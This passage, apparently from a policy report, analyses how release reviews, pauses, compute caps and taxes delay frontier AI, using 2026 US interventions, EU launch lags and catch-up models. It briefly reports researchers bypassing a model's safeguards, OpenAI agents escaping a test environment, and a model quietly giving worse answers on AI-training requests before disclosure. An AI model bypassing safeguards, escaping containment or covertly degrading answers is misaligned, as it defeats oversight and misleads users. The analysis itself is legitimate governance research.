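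| Tax on use that slows adoption by a year | January 2028 | March 2028 | March 2031 |
| Minimum share of compute for customers, which delays the capability a year but speeds adoption by six months | January 2029 | March 2029 | September 2030 |

Only the training cap and the customer minimum move the first date, so only they delay the company's use of the model to build its successor.

### The US actions of June 2026

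In June 2026, the US government intervened in AI releases in three ways. The first was an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The framework applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order doesn't authorize a mandatory license for developing or releasing models.

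The journalist LaCasse reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A 30-day government review can delay public release by more or less than 30 days. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets a model only after the trusted partners have had it, so the wait can exceed 30 days. But if a company would have spent 20 days on its own safety tests anyway and can run them during the government's review, the review adds only 10 days.

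The second intervention was much more abrupt. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few cybersecurity partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. On June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after training a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the researchers' technique.

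The third was a request to OpenAI. On June 26, the company gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) goes further and describes these partners as customers the administration had approved. General release followed on July 9, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

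| Action | Delay to the model's existence | Delay to first partners | Delay to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access framework | None | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, plus any longer partner phase |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | 14 days without Mythos 5 for some US organizations, longer for others | 19 days without Fable 5 |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None | None | 13 days |

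The request caused the full 13 days of delay only if OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. OpenAI might have started with a limited preview anyway, in which case the delay was shorter.

Later releases may be delayed longer or not at all. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic in return for commitments that include working with the government on release protocols for future models, but it kept the right to reimpose the controls. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now choosing which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

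The administration finalized the access framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. The title of Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* suggests that the think tank doesn't consider the framework voluntary in practice. A forecaster therefore has no public text from which to predict the next delay, only two measured delays of about two to three weeks from a period when the government had no settled procedure.

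### Whether training slowed

None of the three actions limited training, and there is no public sign that training slowed. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, just as the controls on Fable 5 ended, so it had evidently kept working on other models.

However, the June 12 order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Fortune (2026). Suppose half of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals, and the new models made researchers 20% faster than the older ones they could still use. The company would then have lost about a twelfth of its research output for the 18 days the controls lasted, or a day and a half of work. Both inputs are invented, but even much larger ones would give a delay of days.

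Release rules can also slow training by diverting staff and chips to safeguards. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. Diverting chips matters less than diverting staff. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips to run automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. If an A100 does a third of an H100's work, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could run the same attacks in under two and a half hours.

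A much longer ban could slow training by reducing the revenue that pays for chips, but it would also free the chips that had been serving customers.

### European release lags

Europe has a longer record of late releases. The table uses the companies' launch dates for four well-known products.

| Product | United States | European Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 21, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 114 days |
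| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 154 days |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 9, 2024 | February 28, 2025 | 81 days |

European law did not cause all of this delay. Companies often launch in one country first because they have limited capacity or haven't finished other languages. Comparing the EU with other foreign markets removes some of the delay caused by these factors. Google brought Bard to most of the world on May 10, 2023, 50 days after the American launch, which leaves 64 days specific to the EU. Google had planned to launch there in mid-June, but Ireland's data protection regulator said it hadn't received enough information about privacy. The regulator's intervention therefore accounts for about the last 30 days. The other 34 could have been legal preparation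 or a business decision. Britain, which has nearly the same data protection law as the EU, got Bard on the same day as the United States, so the text of the law can't be the whole explanation.

Meta AI reached about a dozen other countries in April 2024, seven months after its American debut, so causes specific to Europe account for at most 11 months of the 18-month European delay. One of those causes was clearly legal, since Meta shelved its European launch in June 2024 after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' posts.

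Apple's delay is the easiest to explain. Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes obligations on the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Europeans who set their Macs to American English could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024. For an English-speaking iPhone owner in Dublin, the five-month delay therefore looks like the effect of the law, or at least of Apple's reaction to it. A German speaker would have waited until the spring of 2025 anyway, because Apple didn't support German until then. Sora's delay is harder to explain, because Britain waited as long as the EU did and so EU law alone doesn't account for it.

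These lags also overstate how long Europeans went without the capability. Most could use ChatGPT while they waited for Bard. Legal restrictions outside Europe can also cause such lags. When the US government let Mythos 5 return in June 2026, it approved American organizations first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when Fable 5 came back.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

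A limit on the leading developers works only until another developer can build the same thing, and as software improves, more developers have enough compute to do so each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of s every year, a developer with 1/k of the leader's compute reaches the capability ln k / ln s years later. The table applies this formula to two rates of software progress from earlier sections, threefold and tenfold a year.

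| Developer's compute, relative to the first to get there | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year | Wait if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 4 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 12 months |
| A hundredth | 50 months | 24 months |
| A thousandth | 75 months | 36 months |

Suppose one company can build a dangerous model today, ten have at least a tenth of its compute, and a hundred have at least a hundredth. At the slower rate, a regulator would have to watch ten companies in about two years and a hundred in about four. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues that this growth could eventually make a ceiling on capabilities unenforceable. The temptation to break the ceiling also grows, because a defector could jump further ahead.

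These waits assume that everyone's compute stays constant and that nobody copies. In practice, followers add compute and copy the leaders, and the best open-weight models trail the frontier by months rather than years.

For release limits, delay is counted from when the capability first exists. In the first table, the company has it in January 2028 and would release it in March. If a follower publishes an equivalent model in July, a rule that holds the release until September keeps the capability from the public for four extra months rather than six. Holding the model back might also delay the follower, which would have nothing to distill, so the true figure could be between four and six months.

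When Fable 5 was withdrawn, the relevant capability had already spread. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public, could identify the vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers reported Fable finding. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 for 19 days did not delay that particular misuse. The government may instead have worried that a better bypass would expose the underlying model's much stronger hacking abilities. No such bypass had been found by June 30, but nobody could rule one out.

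The price of using a model of a given capability is also falling. OpenAI charges half as much for GPT-5.6 Terra as for GPT-5.5, which it roughly matches in performance. This is one company's pricing decision, so it is weak evidence about how fast training costs fall.

### What holding back a release can achieve

The strongest argument for delaying a release is that defenders can use the time. Suppose a new model can find 300 serious flaws in widely used software, and trusted partners can fix 10 a day. With a 30-day head start, they fix all 300. With the 14 days that some in the industry wanted, they fix 140, and attackers can look for the other 160 as soon as the model comes out. Each fix also has to reach the rural hospitals and community banks that the executive order mentions, which could take much longer than writing it.

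Delaying release helps defenders only if they have the model while attackers don't. From June 12 to June 26, Anthropic's cybersecurity partners lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Attackers who relied on other models were unaffected, so the delay probably helped them during those two weeks. The limited release of GPT-5.6 was better designed in this respect, although OpenAI complained that it still kept the model from many defenders.

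Companies can also reduce misuse without delaying the whole model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a biology filter that it knew was too broad, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". The filter switched a reporter to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Fable 5 came out on June 9 without some of its capabilities, so estimates of release delay should use the date when the relevant capability became available.

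For job losses, the date a model comes into use matters most, because it displaces workers only once people use it. A 30-day review would do very little to delay those losses if adoption takes years. Calero would instead tax the use of AI systems above a certain capability level. Harm to workers probably rises smoothly with use, which suits a tax, whereas a catastrophe might follow from crossing a single threshold, which suits a hard cap on research and training. A flat tax on all AI output would be worse, because it would also fall on tools that help people do their jobs.

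The case for slowing adoption is stronger if AI spreads quickly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a capable enough AI could manage its own introduction, for example by doing the work of an IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire. But the same author expects AI that surpasses top human experts to arrive a median of four years after AI that can do most knowledge work, before the earlier AI has finished spreading. A tax on use could give workers more time without delaying the arrival of AI that surpasses top experts.

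### Stronger models inside companies

Delaying release but not training widens the gap between the models a company uses internally and those everyone else can see. By dprkay's conversion, Anthropic's internal models have been about three weeks ahead of its public ones. A review that added a full 30 days would increase that lead to about 51 days. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, internal models would be able to handle tasks about 38% longer than public models can, up from about 14%.

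A delay of the same length covers more progress as AI research speeds up. If progress became five times as fast, the time horizon would double about every 22 days. With a 51-day delay, internal models could then handle tasks five times as long as public models could. A fixed review period would therefore hide the most progress from outsiders during a fast takeoff, when they most need to know what companies have.

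Companies also run models that they haven't released. No review at the point of release could have stopped the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in 2026. Outsiders also find problems that a company's own testers miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but they can't do so without access to the model.

Early government access answers part of this objection, since officials would see a model before the public does. The executive order also lets developers consult the government about models still under development. But the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether officials see how a company uses its models internally. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research organization LawAI called for mandatory incident reports and "greater visibility into internal deployments". A release delay could be combined with such a requirement and seems considerably less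 attractive without one.

A company can also widen the gap on its own. Understanding AI reports that when users ask Fable 5 for help with training frontier language models, it redirects the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers without telling the user, but after a backlash Anthropic began disclosing the downgrade. If Anthropic's own researchers don't face this filter, they have a better AI research assistant than any of their customers, no matter how quickly the company releases its models.

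The nine-month rule for models used in AI research would do the opposite, probably creating what the AI Futures Project calls a "negative internal-public gap". If a model went on sale three weeks after it finished training, the public could use it about eight months before its developer could use it for AI research. Adding a 30-day review would shorten that gap to about seven months, and a release ban of nine months or more would eliminate it.

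The rule would also give the company a reason to release models sooner. Today, a company that keeps a model to itself loses sales but gains a research tool that its competitors lack. Under the rule, it would still lose the sales but gain little. The public and regulators would then have months to learn what the model can do before it helped build a stronger one.

Unless the rule also covered customers, a foreign developer or a small start-up could rent the new model and use it for AI research months before the company that made it could. A filter like Fable 5's would help prevent this, but only for models whose weights stay private.

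## How much delay survives when a restriction ends

A developer can make up some of its lost time once a restriction ends. Gross delay is the largest delay the restriction causes to any milestone. Rebound is the part the developer later recovers, and net delay is what remains at a particular later milestone. If a pause puts a developer 12 months behind and the developer recovers 7 of those months before reaching top-expert-dominating AI, the net delay to that milestone is 5 months.

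The size of the rebound depends on the overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 AI Impacts analysis, defines overhang as how much leading developers could quickly raise capabilities if allowed, especially by using more training compute. If a developer could immediately train with ten times as much compute as the restriction allows, the overhang is one order of magnitude.

### Chips, algorithms and money

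Chips are the most visible thing that accumulates during a restriction. A developer whose compute quadruples every year has four times as much after a year-long pause. It can use the chips to serve customers during the pause and move them back to research on the day the rule ends.

Algorithmic progress also accumulates during a restriction if the rule lets research continue. Suppose a one-year ban covers only large training runs. If compute grows fourfold that year and software efficiency grows 3.5-fold, the first run after the ban could have 14 times the effective compute of the last run before it. That equals a year's normal growth, so the developer could return to its old path with that one run, and the net delay to later milestones would be about zero. A ban that also stopped capabilities research would leave the developer much less accumulated progress to catch up with.

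Money is harder to turn into progress. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero points out that cheaper chips and better methods raise the expected return on a training run, so investors may offer more after a ban than they did before it. But the money only helps if chips are available. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, most of it outside the frontier companies, so a returning developer could try to outbid other users. Building new capacity takes much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site. In April 2026, Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* argued that supply constraints kept companies from spending as much on compute as they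 wanted.

### Two premises

According to AI Impacts, the argument that developers make up for a pause with faster progress later holds only if the rule ends suddenly or developers suddenly get around it, and if progress can return to roughly where it would have been without the pause.

Regulations rarely end suddenly. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* observes that the coalition behind a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to end, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence than before. Governments also tend to replace a ban with permanent rules, as they did after the pauses in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research.

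This objection is weaker for AI. A court could strike a rule down, or a foreign breakthrough could frighten a government into repealing it. The US government lifted its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks. The AI Futures Project even reassures critics that the United States could quickly speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Companies that must use 70% of their compute to serve customers would also keep earning money they could use to lobby.

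Whether progress can catch up is less clear. AI Impacts describes two extreme cases. In one, developers return to an underlying curve as soon as the rule ends. In the other, they resume at their old rate, so a one-year pause delays progress by a year. AI Impacts expects the truth to be in between but doesn't know where. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, and a pause also deprives them of the revenue, data and research help that better models would have provided.

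A ban could shrink the overhang. Investors may move their money elsewhere, and researchers may change careers and be slow to return. AI is also one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a long ban would reduce demand for them and slow their improvement. Calero thinks this matters for a five-year cap but not for a six-month pause.

These effects should be smallest for partial measures. A rule that moves compute from research to customers preserves most of the demand for chips, and a rule in one country leaves foreign buyers in the market. So the features that make a partial measure easier to tolerate also make a rebound more likely.

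Other technologies offer little evidence of rebounds. AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. Land speed records stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War. Jet engines improved in the meantime, but the military had priority in using them. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, records rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend, and then stalled again. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a commenter said the US navy between the world wars might be a similar case, but still thought overhang was uncommon.

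The search shows that catch-up growth isn't the normal result of a pause. The search is weaker evidence about AI, because few technologies depend so heavily on an input that grows so fast. In the one case that fits, the input kept improving because it had another market. A partial AI measure would create the same situation.

### Starting a year late

The scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* can also be used to calculate the rebound from accumulated chips. It assumes that total compute quadruples every year and that research speed grows with the square root of research compute. Suppose a developer pauses capabilities research for a year at the start of what would have been an 18-month takeoff. Its compute quadruples during the pause, so it can then follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of its usual half. If it does, it reaches every milestone exactly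 12 months late.

It recovers part of the year only if it spends more than an eighth. The next table is calculated from the same model.

| Share of compute spent on capabilities research after the pause | Top-expert-dominating AI arrives | Months recovered | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Month 30.0 | 0 | 12.0 months |
| 25% | Month 26.4 | 3.6 | 8.4 months |
| 50% | Month 23.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 months |
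| 100% | Month 20.6 | 9.4 | 2.6 months |

A developer that returns to using its usual half of its compute for development recovers more than half of the lost year. Even if it stopped serving customers and used all its compute for development, it would still arrive 2.6 months late. To recover the whole year by month 18, it would need about 2.4 times the compute it owned, so it would have to rent the rest.

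For a developer that returns to its usual share, the calculation reduces to a short formula. Because research speed at a given capability doubles every year, the research done by year *t* without a pause is proportional to 2^t − 1. After a pause of *d* years at the start, it is proportional to 2^t − 2^d. A milestone that would have arrived in year *T* therefore arrives in year

t = log₂(2^T + 2^d − 1)

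With *T* = 1.5 and *d* = 1, this gives 1.94 years, or 23.2 months. A milestone originally three years away would be only 2 months late. The gross delay is still 12 months, because the first capability gain after the Automated Coder comes a year late.

The rebound also shortens the takeoff. Once research resumes at the usual share, the developer gets from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI in 11 months instead of 18, and crosses the second half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. A pause can therefore delay the final milestone by five months and still leave less time in the stage that the AI Futures Project considers most dangerous.

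All of this assumes that chips keep accumulating at the old rate during the pause. If the pause reduced investment so that compute only doubled that year, the net delay would be 8.4 months rather than 5.2. If compute didn't grow at all, there would be no rebound.

### A pause, a rising cap and a tax

This comparison applies three kinds of rule to the same developer, each starting at the Automated Coder. The first is a six-month pause on capabilities research. The second is a cap that cuts research compute to a quarter and then lets it double every year, while total compute quadruples. In this model, the developer then follows its original path at exactly half speed. The third is a tax high enough that the developer uses only a quarter of the research compute it otherwise would.

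| Rule | Gross delay | Rebound | Net delay at top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 6.0 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Rising cap, lifted after a year | 6.0 months | 2.7 months | 3.3 months |
| Rising cap, kept until the milestone | 18.0 months | 0 | 18.0 months |
| Permanent tax with a constant effect | 8.6 months | 0 | 8.6 months |
| Permanent tax whose effect fades within a year | 2.5 months | 1.0 month | 1.5 months |

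The pause and the one-year cap put the developer equally far behind, but more of the cap's delay survives because the cap ends later, leaving less time to catch up before the milestone. The timing of a pause matters too. If the same six-month pause began in month 12, it would leave a net delay of 4.4 months.

Keeping the cap in place affects the delay far more than the cap's form does. A permanent cap also delays the milestone much longer than a permanent tax with the same initial effect, because the permitted research compute falls further behind the developer's total compute every month, while a taxed developer's research compute grows in step with its total.

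A tax might become less effective over time, however. Calero expects developers to pay more willingly as AI becomes more valuable, which releases some of the overhang gradually but means the tax slows research less. The last row is an extreme case, in which the tax no longer reduces research at all after 12 months. A government could prevent this by raising the rate, if it could tell how fast the effect was fading.

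### What slows the rebound

In the model, a developer can convert chips into progress immediately. In practice, a large training run takes weeks or months, and researchers with four times the chips still can't learn from a run before it finishes.

Suppose a developer would have trained three models during a one-year ban, each using lessons from the one before. When the ban ends, the developer has enough chips to train the third model immediately. If that run would fail without lessons from the first two, the developer has to train those first. At two months each, they delay the third model by four months, however much compute the developer has. Nobody knows how many intermediate steps developers could skip. AI Impacts thinks a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a developer that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, but can't say how much better.

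Governments have more control over how the rule ends. The late-start table can also be read as a list of exit rules. If regulators ended a year-long pause but held capabilities research to an eighth of compute, development would resume at its original pace and the full 12 months of delay would survive. Raising the limit to a quarter would lose 3.6 of those months. AI Impacts therefore prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety evaluations of large training runs, to a ceiling that expires. Calero suggests raising a cap slowly until it reaches the largest run that is physically practical, when there would be no overhang left to release.

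### Why the rule gets harder to keep

A long restriction leaves less time for a rebound but gives the overhang more time to grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines an extreme case, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement that pauses software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would take about two weeks after a collapse of the agreement in 2033, and less than a day after a collapse in 2040.

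The second figure is hard to believe, because it extends a rough estimate across four orders of magnitude and ignores the time training runs and successive experiments take. But the incentive to cheat doesn't depend on the exact number. A country that broke the agreement could use its accumulated chips and every algorithm the agreement had made public but banned as too dangerous. Each side would know the other could do this, and might break the agreement first out of fear. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute to try. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), compute growth alone shortens a rival's catch-up time from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of a mutual pause and 5.7 after two.

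To deter violations, the AI Futures Project proposes placing each country's data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that either country would attack, since the one that punished a violation would expect to lose its own data centers in return. Forethought leans toward limiting chip production first and letting software improve slowly, partly because governments could add chips later more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

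The AI Futures Project thinks the problem is less serious for domestic rules, because they would probably end before so much compute built up. By Forethought's conversion, one year's fourfold growth in compute would make later progress about 2.6 times as fast, compared with 25 times after a hundredfold increase.

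## Slowing the leading developer while rivals continue

Unlike an agreement with China, domestic rules are limited because foreign developers keep working while American ones hold back. If American companies halted completely, they would stay ahead only until a follower reached the capability at which they stopped, a period called the catch-up time. After that, the United States would have to restart or fall behind, and a longer American halt could no longer prevent that capability from being developed elsewhere.

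The AI Futures Project bases its one-year limit for domestic rules on this reasoning. Both of its figures, a Chinese lag of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of about a year, are judgments. The lag is close to the 3 to 8 months that evaluators measured in 2026. The catch-up time is much harder to check, because nobody has seen Chinese developers catch up with an American frontier that had stopped advancing.

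### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

A follower that did all its own research would need about six months to close a six-month lag at its usual speed. But Chinese developers also learn from American models and algorithms. If American progress halts, they have less left to copy as they catch up, so they slow down.

Gan turns this into a model in which diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap every month:

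follower's speed = *a* + δ × gap

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If *a* stays constant and the leader halts, the gap reaches zero after

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

For example, if the gap is measured in months of progress at the leader's old speed, a follower that keeps pace six months behind has a gap of 6. If about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, its own research runs at 0.2 of the leader's speed, and δ, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, is about 13%.

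| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap, in months of progress | Follower's speed, relative to before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes half the gap in less than four months and needs another eight for the rest.

The formula also gives the share of progress that must come from diffusion for a given lag and catch-up time. If the catch-up time is 12 months, that share is 94% for a 4-month lag, 80% for a 6-month lag and 58% for an 8-month lag. Without diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lag.

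Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then fitted the follower's own research speed and δ to match them, so Gan's 12 months is not independent support for the AI Futures Project's guess. In the full version of the model, compute grows and AI speeds up research, so the fitted numbers differ slightly. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that 81% share, which is the value the model needs to make the lag and the catch-up time consistent.

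### How much China depends on American research

The fitted follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which in Gan's model is the speed a developer could reach with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

Chinese developers have far more compute than that. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this company-level advantage makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. Chinese research would then run at about 53% of American speed, rather than 13%.

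Gan also tried stronger followers, keeping the six-month lag but replacing some of the diffusion with own research.

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | After a 1-year mutual pause | After a 2-year mutual pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
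| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 71% | 0 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | 0 | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Interpolating at 53% gives a catch-up time of about 7 months. If Chinese researchers use each chip as productively as American researchers do, the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate is too long. It could be right if Chinese companies use their chips less efficiently, have less experience with frontier training or devote a larger share of their compute to serving customers.

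The last two columns cover a pause that both countries observe at first. Catch-up times fall during the pause because both sides keep adding chips. After two years, even a leader facing the weakest follower would have only 5.7 months to notice a breach and restart.

China could also catch up faster by pooling its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one developer. By the estimates in earlier sections, China has roughly 10% to 14% of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI alone had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. A single Chinese project with all of the country's chips would therefore be near the last row of the table, where the catch-up time is 4.4 months. This is an extreme case, since China would have to stop using AI for almost everything else. CSIS also expects the largest training runs to need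 millions of chips by 2030, which would make it harder for China to keep up by pooling its chips.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down instead of halting can stay ahead for longer. In the simple version of Gan's model, the gap moves toward (leader's speed − *a*) / δ, where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower therefore never passes a leader that stays faster than *a*, which in the earlier example is about a fifth of the leader's old speed. At half its old speed, that leader's lead would shrink from 6 months of progress toward 2.2. At a tenth, it would lose the lead after about 16 months.

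A slowdown can therefore delay AI by more than the catch-up time. In the full model, a leader that limits capabilities research to 5% of its compute completes the takeoff in 33 months instead of 18, a delay of 15 months, and stays ahead throughout. The smallest share that keeps it ahead is about 0.85%, which lengthens the takeoff to 47 months. The follower is also delayed, because most of its progress depends on the leader's.

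This possibility mostly disappears if the follower is stronger. If the follower's own research ran at 53% of the leader's speed, the leader would need to keep about 14% of its compute on capabilities to be sure of staying ahead. Its takeoff would then last 26 months, a delay of only 8 months.

The leader can also stay ahead without having much time to react. At a 5% share, the catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months during the takeoff. At 0.85%, it reaches zero just as the leader finishes, so the leader could lose its position after any accident or unexpected Chinese advance along the way.

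How much it matters if a follower overtakes a paused leader depends on what a temporary lead is good for. Gan simulates a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly keeps working. The follower passes the leader's frozen frontier after a year, but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts with far more chips and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the leader could pause for much longer than the follower takes to catch up. But a follower doing its own research at 53% of the leader's speed would reach it by about month 28, before the leader restarted.

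### Domestic rules that raise the world's risk

A rule that slows the leader can make the leader's own AI safer but the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, each country's AI has a monthly chance of causing a catastrophe, which rises with the AI's capability and falls as safety research accumulates. The risk levels are illustrative, so the comparison between rules matters more than the percentages.

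| Rule on the leader | Catastrophe risk if there were no follower | World's risk with the follower racing | Part of the world's risk from the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% | 13 points |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 65% | 97% | 47 points |
| Only older models may do AI research | 68% | 87% | 36 points |

The last two rules slow the leader mainly late in the takeoff, when its AI is already very capable. The follower then nearly catches up, and the world spends extra months with two developers running highly dangerous systems. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. A rule that limits capabilities research to 5% of compute and reserves 25% for safety spreads the delay over the whole takeoff and lowers the world's risk to 41%.

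The AI Futures Project wants slowdowns to add time late in the takeoff. That time may well be the most valuable for a leader without rivals, but a follower can use the same months to catch up.

The result depends heavily on Gan's main-case assumption that the first country to reach top-expert-dominating AI ends the danger in both, perhaps by using its AI for defense. Each month of delay for the leader then gives the follower another month in which it can cause a catastrophe. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, the world's risk is 99% in a race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the limit to older models, so neither rule adds to the risk or reduces it much.

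### Slowing the follower and stopping theft

A government can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower. Chip controls reduce the follower's own research, while better security and safeguards against distillation reduce diffusion. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the lag is 6 months, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Cutting the follower's own research helps twice as much as cutting diffusion if the lag is 8 months, but only half as much if it is 4 months.

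Larger cuts also add only modest delays. In Gan's full model, reducing the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9.

These figures assume that the cut in diffusion begins when the leader halts, with the follower six months behind. Cutting diffusion earlier would help much more. In the simple version, if the leader halved diffusion while running at full speed, its lead would grow toward 12 months of progress over the following years, and the catch-up time would approach 24 months. A government that expects to need a slowdown therefore has a strong reason to improve security well beforehand.

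Theft is worse for the leader than ordinary diffusion because a rival that steals the weights of the leader's best model catches up to it immediately. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. He cites RAND for the view that American companies are not on track to secure their models against a state.

If the chance of such a theft were 5% a month, a 12-month catch-up time would have a 54% chance (0.95^12) of surviving intact, and the leader could expect to use about 9 of the 12 months. At 10% a month, those figures fall to 28% and about 7 months. Nobody knows the real chance, but the leader could easily have much less than the full 12 months to use.

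Poor security is also an argument for slowing down. If a company halts development, thieves can steal only its existing models, not the stronger ones it would have built. The AI Futures Project argues that racing to superhuman AI with today's security could give China the same AI almost immediately. Slowing down while quickly improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman. This works only if companies use the extra time to improve security, which a slowdown doesn't by itself make them do.

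### Spending a lead on safety

Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to describe a developer slowing down alone to spend more time on safety, when it is far enough ahead to do so without falling behind. The alternative is to slow down even if others overtake it, which he calls "dropping out of the race". A company that drops out can still publish safety research, but the remaining companies create the danger it was trying to avoid.

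A leading developer can use its lead to slow down without a treaty, and doing so gives no government or company new power over the others. But leads may be very short if everyone is racing, including developers who race to gain a lead they can use to work on safety.

Plans of this kind assume quite different amounts of time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes one plan in which the leading company uses a lead of 2 to 9 months and another in which the US government secures 1 to 3 years. A summary titled *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that American or foreign competitors would overtake the leading company within 1 to 12 months. It warns that a plan with such limited resources doesn't ensure a high degree of safety.

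Opponents of a slowdown think the United States can't spare the time. Some, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think any American slowdown helps China. Anthropic itself has argued that America mostly needs to avoid squandering its advantage. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint could help authoritarian countries gain lasting dominance.

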